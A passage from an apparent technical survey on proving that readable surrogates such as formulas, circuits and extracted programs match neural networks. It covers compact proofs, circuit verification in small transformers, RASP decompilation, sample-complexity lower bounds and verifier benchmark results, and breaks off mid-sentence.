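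The shorter proofs bound the parts of the network separately and combine their worst cases. This causes the dependency problem again, because the worst cases may need different values of the same variable. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f is −y, g is y + 0.1z, and y and z are between 0 and 1. The separate minima are −1 and 0, which sum to −1, but the true minimum is 0. Gross and colleagues first average g over z, which gives y + 0.05, and add this to f. The y terms cancel and leave 0.05. The rest of g, 0.1z − 0.05, has a minimum of −0.05, so the new bound is 0, which equals the true minimum. In the transformers, this step doubled the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

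A proof has to assume that every part the explanation leaves out adds as much error as it could. For some of the short proofs, Gross and colleagues replaced the table of attention scores with its largest simple component, which captures the tendency to attend more to larger numbers. The bounds tended to be tighter for networks in which this component was larger relative to the rest. This suggests that a more faithful explanation gives a better bound at the same proof length, although the relation was fairly loose and explained 41% of the variation for the kind of proof where it was clearest.

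### When unexplained errors compound

The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and its simple approximation has only a small error. To save more operations, Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix separately. The errors were again small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine in the product. The error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof could guarantee only a trivial level of accuracy.

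This is the ten-layer problem in another form. The errors probably look like noise and mostly don't line up with the directions that later matrices stretch most. But proving this would require either a reason why it holds or multiplying the matrices out in full, which the short proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't compound. They suggest that researchers might in future settle for estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case proofs.

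*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that learn to combine elements of a group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had published conflicting explanations of these networks. The paper turns its own explanation and an earlier one into proofs of accuracy, and finds that its own explanation gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. Such proofs are a useful way to compare rival explanations, even for someone who doesn't need the guarantee.

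In both studies, people had to devise the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such proofs from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that uses one shared list of features to describe the activity in several layers of a network. The error at each layer is at most the previous layer's error times the layer's Lipschitz constant, plus the new error that layer adds. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the same sum as before.

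Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. The paper reduces this part by penalising such overlaps during training. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, this raised the largest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the activity. The bounds were informative for a single feed-forward layer but vacuous (they ruled nothing out) for the whole model. This result does not solve the problem of scaling compact proofs to much larger models, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) had already called open.

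A smaller domain makes the errors easier to control. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take an observation about attention at one input and certify that it holds for a bounded set of nearby inputs. For instance, they can check whether the most attended positions stay the same throughout the set. They use a curved generalisation of zonotopes that keeps the attention weights summing to 1. Such a certificate can confirm one step of an explanation near a given input, but it doesn't bound the difference between the network's output and a surrogate's.

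## Checking extracted programs against transformer circuits

Researchers usually try to explain a language model one behaviour at a time, such as how it picks the right closing quotation mark. They look for a circuit, the part of the network that produces the behaviour. A transformer consists of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each component reads the outputs of earlier ones, so we can draw the network as a graph with an edge wherever one component feeds another. A circuit keeps part of this graph and replaces the outputs of everything else with constants, often zeros. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2020 research programme that described networks as features connected by understandable algorithms.

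A circuit is a smaller neural network that a person may still be unable to read. The readable surrogate is a program that describes what the circuit does. A claim about the original network then requires the circuit to match the network and the program to match the circuit.

### What changes when the inputs are text

A language model reads text as a list of tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so branch and bound can't repeatedly halve a box of prompts as it does a box of numbers. A Lipschitz constant doesn't help much either, because replacing one double quote with a single quote can correctly reverse the answer.

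For a fixed list of prompts, we can check the claim without any of these methods by running the network and the program on each prompt and comparing the results. Apart from rounding, agreement on every prompt proves the claim for that list.

There are far too many possible inputs to check them all. With a vocabulary of only 32 tokens, there are about 10^15 prompts of ten tokens, and checking a million per second would take 36 years. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10^47 prompts of the same length. A proof for all prompts has to cover many of them with one argument, as the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues do.

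### Proving that a circuit matches its network

The match between network and circuit is easier to verify for image classifiers, whose inputs are continuous. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The copy has zeros in place of the components outside the circuit. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small box around each chosen image. For classifiers, they compare only the score of the correct class.

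To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues' algorithm starts with the whole network and tries deleting components one at a time. It keeps a deletion only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still matches the network. The usual approach searches the same way but checks only the chosen images. The team ran both versions with three images per circuit, then used the verifier to test the circuits from the usual approach on the boxes surrounding those images.

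| Images | Components in the network | Average circuit, images only | Average circuit, proved | Images-only circuits that match on the boxes | Average time with proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |

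The search without proofs took less than a second. Its circuits are slightly smaller, but most of them stop matching the network somewhere close to the images that produced them. The circuits from the search with proofs all match the network on the boxes, because the search used that test to choose them. The percentages leave out the few cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

The CIFAR-10 network has the most components, and the traffic-sign network has the most weights, about 270,000 as estimated from its layer sizes. Both are tiny compared with a current language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and compact proofs currently work only on small models.

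Replacing the missing components with zeros is somewhat arbitrary, since a component may never output zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, that the circuit matches the network on the chosen images for any values of the missing components that some input in a given region would produce. To check this, the verifier gives the joint network two separate inputs, one for the circuit and one that determines the missing values.

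When they chose circuits using zeros or average values, between 33% and 63% of the circuits met this condition, depending on the network. The search with proofs again reached 100%, but its circuits for CIFAR-10 kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, which hardly simplifies the network. The circuits chosen with zeros or averages were about as large, so the proofs don't explain the size.

The third guarantee concerns the circuit's size. Suppose a network has three components A, B and C, each with output 0 or 1, and its final output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If B and C always have the same value, they cancel, and A alone gives the right answer. But deleting only B or only C breaks the match, so a search that tests single deletions may keep all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match.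 Matching circuits have this property when the first two guarantees are required together and the regions meet certain conditions.

These are proofs about circuits in vision models. None of the circuits is a readable program.

### Encoding a small circuit directly

Somani (2026), an independent researcher, compares circuits with programs on two tasks in the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. In the quote task, the model has to close a quotation with a single or double quote, and in the bracket task, it has to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. The reference program for both is the obvious rule of matching the opening symbol. Somani compares only the scores of the two candidate tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

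His first approach encodes the circuit itself for an SMT solver. He trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and extracted a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six. Each task has exactly 128 possible prompts. The solver proved four properties for both circuits:

- The circuit makes the same choice as the reference program on every prompt.
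- Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter don't affect the choice.
- Every edge matters, in the sense that deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state changes by up to 0.01.

Running the circuit on all 128 prompts, with and without each edge, would settle the first three. Only the fourth covers infinitely many cases, because it involves the internal state, which is continuous.

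The result for the fourth property also depended on the training run. When Somani trained the same design again, the verifier returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 prompts in each task, although it found no violations. The cause was a normalisation step, which rescales the internal numbers using different formulas in different regions. The verifier couldn't handle a set of internal states that crossed from one region to another. A version without the normalisation passed.

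### Checking a program against a stand-in

If a circuit is too complicated to encode for the solver, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit's choices, and the solver compares the program with this network. The result applies to the circuit only if the network and the circuit agree on every input in the domain. If the domain is finite, one can check this by running both on every input.

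He tried this on two circuits, one for quotes and one for brackets, from transformers trained to have few connections. For each circuit, he searched a restricted language of counters, switches and similar parts for a program that fit the data. Both programs agreed with all the examples used to select them.

The solver proved that the bracket program matches the stand-in throughout the declared domain. It refuted the quote program with a three-token input: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. On this input, the circuit and the stand-in choose a single quote, while the program chooses a double quote. The program's choice is probably the correct way to close the quotation, but it doesn't match the circuit's output. The counterexample rules out this program, and Somani takes it to rule out the template the program came from, but a different program might still match.

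### Exact on old prompts, wrong on new ones

Somani then moved to a transformer the size of GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. He selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones, which is as necessary for circuits as it was for formulas. After each round, he added those test prompts to the selection set and generated new ones for the next test.

| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit, fresh score | Bracket circuit, fresh score |
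| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 256 | 256/256 | 247/256 |
| 512 | 256 | 256/256 | 255/256 |
| 768 | 512 | 511/512 | 512/512 |

The bracket circuits in the first two rounds were exact on the prompts that Somani used to select them, but on fresh prompts they made nine errors in the first round and one in the second. In the last round, a quote circuit with 17 edges was also exact on its selection prompts but got one fresh prompt wrong. The two perfect scores for quotes in the earlier rounds don't conflict with this, because 256 correct answers only show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.2%, if we treat the fresh prompts as random draws.

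By the time the bracket circuit achieved a perfect score, it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so it is hard to call it an explanation. The two tasks follow the same rule with different symbols, so the difference in circuit size probably reflects how this particular network learned them rather than their difficulty.

A surrogate can also get a perfect score simply because the test repeats prompts. Somani discarded an earlier pilot with a perfect score as evidence because its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 templates repeated eight times each.

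### Building the program into the model

Somani's third approach changes the network so that he can verify it. An attention head computes how much weight to give each token by multiplying numbers that both depend on the prompt, and a model of this size does so with hundreds of numbers at a time. Encoding these products for a solver was intractable.

The model was already an altered GPT-2, with simpler functions in its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Somani also removed all 25 normalisation steps while training it further. Together, these changes raised its loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.206. He then replaced two attention heads in the quote circuit with short programs that compute where to attend from the tokens and their positions. The content the heads copy from there still depends on learned weights.

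Installing the programs caused 23 errors on 1,280 prompts. Training the whole model again repaired these errors, but removing both programs afterwards did not change the model's choices, so the programs weren't needed for the behaviour. The original model also made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the two heads removed, so it had a second route to the same answer from the start.

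In the end, he froze every other weight and trained only the weights that determine what the two program heads copy and pass on. Without the programs, the model then behaves exactly as it did before this training, so the training can't have created another way around them. The model now made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three edges:

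embedding → first feed-forward block → program head → output scores.

The embedding is the step that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

For a fixed prompt, the program head attends to the same tokens, and the input to each feed-forward unit has a known sign. The circuit therefore reduces to additions and multiplications with known numbers, which the verifier carries out in exact fractions. Checking all four properties for the 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. An earlier encoding that kept every intermediate variable took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt.

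The circuit's choice matches the reference program's on all 1,280 prompts. Deleting any one of the three edges makes the circuit give the same answer to every prompt, so it is wrong on the 640 prompts of one quote type.

The test of the internal state also becomes a short calculation. Each candidate token's score is a weighted sum of the final internal numbers plus a constant. Let m be the right token's lead over the wrong one, and let S be the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If every internal number changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most εS, so the choice is safe exactly when

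m > εS.

With a lead of 3 and S = 150, for example, the choice survives any change smaller than 0.02. The smallest such limit among the 1,280 prompts was 0.0151, above the required 0.01. These changes occur after the circuit has run, so the result measures how clear each decision is but doesn't extend the proof to other prompts.

The result is limited evidence about the original network because Somani verified a circuit in a model that he had altered and calibrated for the purpose. He doesn't claim that the original heads follow the installed programs. The second route is still there, so the altered model gets 1,256 prompts right even without the program heads. The three-edge circuit is therefore only part of the explanation, and removing its program head doesn't break the behaviour.

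The proof also compares only two tokens, so all four properties could hold even if the model scored the word "the" above both quotation marks on every prompt. The proof's domain is the list of 1,280 prompts, which includes every prompt from the last round of selection and testing. Somani reports a counterexample outside this list, a synthetic input of at most three tokens.

### Python programs for attention heads

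Other researchers have extracted programs from larger, unaltered language models, but without proofs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded which tokens each attention head attends to in a set of simple stories. They gave summaries of these patterns to a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. An earlier stage of the project, *ViewLLM* (Hayes, Andreas and Li), includes a short example program that has each token attend to the next one. The final collection has 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150 to generate.

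Agreement was measured by the overlap between the head's attention weights and the program's. Each pair of tokens has two weights, one from the head and one from the program, and the overlap is the sum of the smaller weights divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 80% of its attention on one token and 20% on another, while the program puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

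The best program in the collection for each head had an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama-3B (3 billion). An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%. Since both sets of weights sum to 1 for each token, an overlap of 69% means the program puts about 18% of the attention in the wrong place. For most heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head.

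Hayes and colleagues also replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% in the best case. But in TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Many of the heads they replaced first attend mainly to the first token of the text and contribute little, so a small rise in perplexity doesn't show that the programs capture much.

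On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models kept most of their performance with 30–40% of heads replaced. Each score comes from 200 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a small loss would be hard to detect.

All of this agreement was measured empirically. The programs also determine only which positions a head attends to, so even a perfect match would leave the rest of the head unchanged.

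### Translating a whole transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate complete small transformers into programs written in a version of RASP. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging over them. They prove that if a transformer's normalisation steps are linear, some program in their version of RASP computes exactly the same function, and they show how to construct that program from the weights.

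This exact program is usually unreadable because it has separate variables for the different paths through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer became 56 lines and a four-layer one became 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues then removed whatever seemed to have little effect on the output and replaced learned tables with simple named operations where they could. Both programs shrank to three lines, which compute how often each character has occurred and use these frequencies as scores.

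The proof covers the long program but not the short, readable one. A short program was accepted only if it gave the same output as the network on at least 90% of random test inputs. An input counted as a match only if the two agreed at every position the network was trained to predict. The network's normalisation steps were also replaced with linear ones, which usually changes the network a little. Agreement between the short program and the trained network is therefore measured rather than proved, and an accepted program may differ from the network on up to one test input in ten.

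The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks where the network had learned to handle strings longer than those it trained on. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, it worked for nine of the fourteen networks that had learned to do this. It failed for every task and language where the network hadn't. These failures are consistent with the idea that those networks rely on many special cases and have no short program to find, but they don't prove it.

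One way to avoid the approximation is to train a network that can be read as a program from the start. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) does this with a modified transformer whose variables take a limited number of values. Each feed-forward layer reads only two variables, so trying every pair of values gives a complete lookup table for that layer, which holds even for prompts nobody has tested. The program matches the network exactly by construction, but the method can't be used to explain an ordinary transformer that is already trained.

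### Proofs between programs

If an explanation is a program, software verification tools can check it for inputs of any length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. One example program recognises balanced brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts a string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

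To compare two programs, Jiang and colleagues translate both into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and run them on the same symbols. An existing verifier then searches for a string that one program accepts and the other rejects. If it proves that no such string exists, the programs agree on strings of every length, which no list of test prompts could show. No algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs agree in every case, but on their benchmarks, finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total.

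They find their programs from examples of accepted and rejected strings, not from a trained network, so they prove only that two programs agree. Such a proof could still be useful after extraction. If a long program matches a network on 97% of test inputs and a shorter program provably computes the same function, the shorter one matches the network on the same 97%. Huang and colleagues show that a restricted form of their language can express the same functions as C-RASP, so some of their extracted programs might be simplified this way.

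## How the cost grows with the number of inputs

There are too many ten-token prompts to check one by one. Numerical inputs cause a similar problem because, although each grid cell covers infinitely many inputs, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

### Counting cells

In the running example, interval arithmetic proved a tolerance of 0.1 by dividing [0, 1] into 40 cells. We can extend the example to d inputs by making the network output the average of f(x₁), …, f(x_d) and the formula the average of x₁², …, x_d². With 40 cells per input, the bound on every grid cell is still at most 0.1, but the grid has 40^d cells.

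| Inputs | Cells | Time at a million cells per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 0.00004 seconds |
| 3 | 64,000 | 0.06 seconds |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 68 minutes |
| 10 | 1.05 × 10^16 | 332 years |

A better method needs fewer cells per input, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Linear relaxation needed only two cells in the one-input example. Splitting each of d inputs once gives 2^d cells, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about 10^30 for a hundred. Tightening the tolerance also increases the number of cells more when there are many inputs. Halving the width of the cells doubles their number for one input and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten.

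Branch and bound and the Taylor method of Mathiesen and colleagues save some of this work by splitting only where necessary. If a formula is nonlinear in only two of its seven inputs, the boxes multiply along those two. The solver still has to analyze the network over all seven, and verification can take a long time even with three inputs. Mathiesen and colleagues' comparison of two networks with three inputs took 89 hours.

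### Regions that samples miss

Suppose the network and the surrogate disagree only when all 100 inputs are in the upper half of their ranges. This region covers half the range of every input but only 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31, of the domain's volume. To have a 95% chance of hitting it with uniformly random inputs, a tester needs about 4 × 10^30 samples. A cube that fills just 1% of the domain has to cover 95.5% of the range of each input.

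The 3/N rule for the disagreement rate still holds with 100 inputs, but the exceptions it allows can now include regions that a user would consider large.

The uniform distribution may also poorly describe the inputs people give the network. If all 100 inputs tend to rise and fall together, as related measurements often do, they might all be in the upper half nearly 50% of the time. Sampling real data would then quickly reveal the disagreement. With many inputs, the choice of distribution can matter far more than the number of samples.

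### Why better sampling doesn't help

Choosing the samples more cleverly cannot avoid the exponential growth in general. Suppose a tester knows only the discrepancy at each sample and that the discrepancy never changes by more than the largest change in any input. If the domain is divided into 40^d equal cells, each 1/40 wide, and one cell has no sample inside it, the discrepancy could be zero at every sample and still rise to 1/80 at the centre of that cell. To guarantee that the discrepancy stays below 1/80, the tester therefore needs a sample in every cell, or at least 40^d samples.

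One might hope that knowing more about the network would help, for example that it is a ReLU network with a certain number of layers and limited weights. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, show that this is not enough. They consider algorithms that reconstruct an unknown network from m samples of its output and ask how large m must be for the worst-case error to be at most ε. For networks with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d, and weights no larger than c, they prove for ε = 1/1024 that

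m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

With three layers and c = 1, the bound simplifies to (6d)^d for d inputs. An algorithm then needs at least 5,832 samples for three inputs, 24 million for five, and 6 × 10^17 for ten. The paper's example has 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2, which gives a bound of about 10^160.

The theorem concerns reconstruction, but it also applies to surrogates. A procedure that uses only samples to extract a surrogate for every such network and certify it to within ε is a reconstruction algorithm in this sense, so it needs at least as many samples as the theorem requires.

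The algorithm may pick each sample in light of the earlier results, and it may use randomness. The bound holds anyway. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The algorithm sees only outputs, not weights.
- It has to succeed for every network in the class. Many smaller classes are easy. For example, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable exactly if its degree is below m.
- The tolerance is tight. For three layers, c = 1 and ten inputs, the general version of the bound falls below one sample at ε = 0.1, so it rules nothing out.
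- The error is the worst case. For the average squared error, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d.

Berner and colleagues also measured both errors for a one-input network they trained on 1,000 samples of a rapidly oscillating function. The network's average absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

Jagielski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by hiding a network's activity in a tiny region. Three ReLU units can produce a narrow spike of height 1 in one input. If we add up the spikes for k inputs, subtract k − 1 and apply another ReLU, the result is positive only where all k inputs are near their peaks. If each input can take p values and each spike covers only one of them, the output is nonzero on a fraction p^−k of the domain, and a tester who sees only outputs may need about p^k queries to find it. For ten pixels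 with 256 brightness levels each, a network about 30 units wide could require about 10^24 queries.

This argument requires finite precision and allows very steep spikes, whereas Berner and colleagues limit the weights. In both cases the tester has no access to the weights.

### What the weights change

Consider a network with 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and a single ReLU unit:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ − 99).

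Suppose a network takes 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and computes f(x) = max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − 99), and its surrogate is g(x) = 0. The two differ only in one corner of the domain, which has a volume of about 10^−158, so random samples will almost certainly miss it. Gradient ascent from those samples also fails, because the slope is zero outside that corner. Interval arithmetic bounds the difference in one pass. The sum of the inputs is between 0 and 100, so the network's output is between 0 and 1. This bound is exact, because the output is 1 when every input is 1.

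So a verifier that reads the weights can avoid the lower bounds on samples. Comparing two networks is still coNP-complete, but nobody has proved that coNP-complete problems have no fast general method. The bounds on samples are unconditional, so they will hold for any future algorithm that sees only outputs, however fast the computer.

### Why verifiers can handle images

An image with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels gives a network 3,072 inputs, yet verifiers regularly prove claims about networks that classify such images. They do this by limiting each claim to a very small domain, typically the images whose pixel values each differ from a given image's by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. This domain contains about 10^−6,468 of the volume of all possible images.

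Inside such a box, most ReLU units don't switch. Take a first-layer unit whose weights have absolute values that sum to 20. If no pixel changes by more than 1/255, the unit's input changes by at most 20/255, or about 0.08. The unit can switch only if its input for the original image was within 0.08 of zero. Over all possible images, its input varies across a range 20 wide, and the unit probably switches somewhere.

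Units that can't switch are linear, so they need no splitting. If only 20 units can switch, there are at most 2^20 combinations, about a million, however many pixels the image has, and good bounds usually eliminate most of them. In deeper layers, the ranges of possible inputs are wider and more units can switch, which is why a slightly larger box can be much harder to verify.

One benchmark in the 2026 contest for network verifiers uses a program called ReluSplitter, according to Ladner and colleagues. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch, without changing the function the network computes. This makes the same property harder to verify. A simple tool that computes linear bounds without branching proved 28 of the benchmark's 96 true properties. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 96.

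The results of α,β-CROWN on some other benchmarks show how far such tools reach:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| VGGNet16, images | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet, images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
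| Safety certificates, whole domain | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Lattice networks, whole domain | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 20 | 12 | 32 |

No tool proved any claim in the benchmark with the most inputs, because all six claims were false. A single counterexample can refute a claim with any number of inputs. Among the contest benchmarks where tools did prove claims, the one for VGGNet16, a well-known image classifier, has the most inputs. Some of its 18 claims let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 inputs change slightly.

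The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 cases undecided. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 and received full points because nobody supplied a counterexample, but the next-best result was 123, so I would want independent confirmation. The lattice networks have only two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Several tools settled every claim about them over the whole input domain.

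Claims about whole domains are rare in the contest. The safety certificates are an exception. These networks are meant to guarantee that a controlled system stays within its limits, so a verifier has to cover every state the system can be in. Their designers point out that most other benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods or parts of the input space.

### Making the problem smaller

To check a surrogate for a network with many inputs, one usually has to weaken the claim or find some special structure.

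**Small neighbourhoods.** Certifying a formula near one input point can work with thousands of input variables, and is useful if the formula is meant to explain a single decision. The certificate doesn't cover points outside that neighbourhood. Combining many neighbourhoods doesn't help much, because even a billion boxes of the size used for images would cover a negligible part of the domain.

If we vary only three of the 100 inputs and fix the other 97 at typical values, the grid again has 64,000 cells, but the result holds only on that three-dimensional slice. Even if the formula uses only those three inputs, we still can't ignore the others, because the network may respond to them.

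The other inputs can also vary a little. If each of the 97 can move by up to 0.01, and the discrepancy changes by at most 0.1 per unit change in any of them, they add at most 97 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.097 to the bound. If each can move by up to 0.5, they add up to 4.85, which probably makes the bound too loose to be useful.

**A low-dimensional latent space.** Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all images, so a network called a generator can produce them from a few numbers, called latent variables. Placing the generator in front of the network under test gives a combined network with few inputs. One benchmark in the contest does this with images of a vehicle ahead on the road. Its five inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 claims.

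Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a real camera image outside that set. Someone would also have to show that the generator covers the relevant images, and that requirement is hard to state formally.

Another benchmark combines this approach with a surrogate check. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, and a generator reduces the inputs to four: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two latent variables. The surrogate is a set of linear formulas, each with its own region and error margin. For each formula, the verifier must prove that the network stays within the margin throughout the region. Eight of the proof-based tools settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and refuting one.

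SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs without proving anything, gave the same 60 answers. This suggests that careful searching can be reliable with four inputs. But SobolBox gave two wrong answers on the road images, which involved five inputs.

**Separable structure.** In the extended running example, the discrepancy is an average of terms that each depend on one input, so we can bound each term separately. This takes 400 cells for ten inputs instead of 10^16. It doesn't loosen the bound, because the inputs vary independently and every term can reach its worst case at once. If some terms depend on two inputs, each of those terms needs 1,600 cells, which is still manageable.

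An ordinary network rarely separates so neatly. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network consists of functions of one variable by design, but it may need a great many of them. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, consider all functions on the unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in size. They prove that a KAN design able to approximate every one of these functions to within ε needs a number of coefficients at least proportional to

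(ε₀/ε)^(d/(4n)),

where ε₀ doesn't depend on the number of inputs d. For n = 1 and ε = ε₀/16, this is 2^d. So even though we can certify a KAN curve by curve, the network itself may have to be exponentially large.

The bound doesn't apply to functions with a suitable structure. Ni and colleagues cite earlier work on functions built as a tree, in which every node combines two values. An ordinary network with matching connections can approximate such a function, and the number of units it needs grows only in proportion to d − 1, where d is the number of inputs. This favourable growth therefore comes from the function's structure and isn't unique to KANs. In the paper's experiments, KANs had a large advantage over ordinary networks when each nonlinear part of the target depended on one input, but the advantage could shrink sharply when a part combined several inputs.

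Teuber and colleagues require two classifiers to agree only where the first one is confident. This removes the hardest cases, those near the boundary between two classes, though it doesn't reduce the number of inputs. They can then prove claims about larger parts of the input space than the usual small neighbourhoods.

The resulting guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the network is unsure. Readers can't tell from the formula alone whether a given input is covered, so they would have to run the network. The network can also be confident and wrong. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on the network's confidence and point to separate research on calibration, which trains networks so that their confidence matches how often they are right.

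### Input sizes reached so far

For branch and bound, the largest proofs near a single image involve over 25,000 times as many inputs as the largest whole-domain proofs in the table below. These input counts are examples from published work, not strict limits.

| Method | Guarantee | Access needed | Inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | Limit on the disagreement rate, with stated confidence | Outputs | 80 (Carlini and colleagues) |
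| Fitting a function with a margin | Margin holds on most of the region, with stated confidence | Outputs | 784, near one image (Li and colleagues) |
| Searching for a counterexample | None if the search fails | Outputs, often gradients | 1.2 million (Ladner and colleagues) |
| Running every input | Exact result | Outputs | 4 tokens, 16.8 million combinations (Gross and colleagues) |
| Grid with a Lipschitz constant | Sound bound | Outputs and a proven constant | 1 per KAN curve (Schwartz and colleagues, without the correction between grid points) |
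| Linear bounds with branch and bound, local | Proof or counterexample, if it finishes | Weights | 150,528, near one image (Ladner and colleagues) |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound, whole domain | Proof or counterexample, if it finishes | Weights | 2–6 (Ladner and colleagues) |
| Nonlinear SMT solver (dReal) | Proof, or a possible counterexample within a small slack | Weights | 3, whole domain (Mathiesen and colleagues) |
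| Taylor expansion with a network verifier | Proof or counterexample, if it finishes | Weights | 7, whole domain (Mathiesen and colleagues) |
| Differential verification | Proof or counterexample, if it finishes | Weights of two similar networks | 784 on limited regions, 16 for confident inputs (Teuber and colleagues) |
| Compact proof from an explanation | Sound lower bound on average accuracy | Weights and an explanation of them | 4 tokens (Gross and colleagues) |

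## What a proven bound says about the network in use

A certificate is useful if a reader can apply conclusions about the surrogate to the network. Some conclusions carry over directly, and others need a margin that depends on the tolerance ε.

### Conclusions that carry over

If a surrogate's class scores are all within ε of the network's, and its top score exceeds every other by more than 2ε, the network picks the same class. With ε = 0.1 and surrogate scores of 3.0 and 2.7, the network's score is at least 2.9 for the first class and at most 2.8 for the second. With surrogate scores of 3.0 and 2.85, the network could pick either class. The condition involves only the surrogate's scores, so a reader can check it without running the network, unlike Teuber and colleagues' condition on the network's confidence.

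Limits on a single output work the same way. If the surrogate stays at least ε below a safety limit, the network stays within the limit. In the running example, the surrogate is x² and ε is 0.0625. With a limit of 0.9, the network stays within the limit wherever x² is at most 0.8375 and exceeds it wherever x² is above 0.9625. Between these values, the certificate doesn't show whether the network exceeds the limit.

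A proven bound ε on the difference between the formula's output and the network's does not limit the difference between their slopes. The formula x² rises everywhere between 0 and 1, but a network could stay within 0.0625 of it and still fall on many short intervals. If the formula rises by more than 2ε between two inputs, however, the network's output must also be higher at the second one.

### When outputs become inputs

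A controller or simulator often feeds each output back in as the next input. Suppose the network and the surrogate start from the same state, and let L be the surrogate's Lipschitz constant. Errors build up over time steps just as they do over layers, so after n steps the distance between the two states is at most

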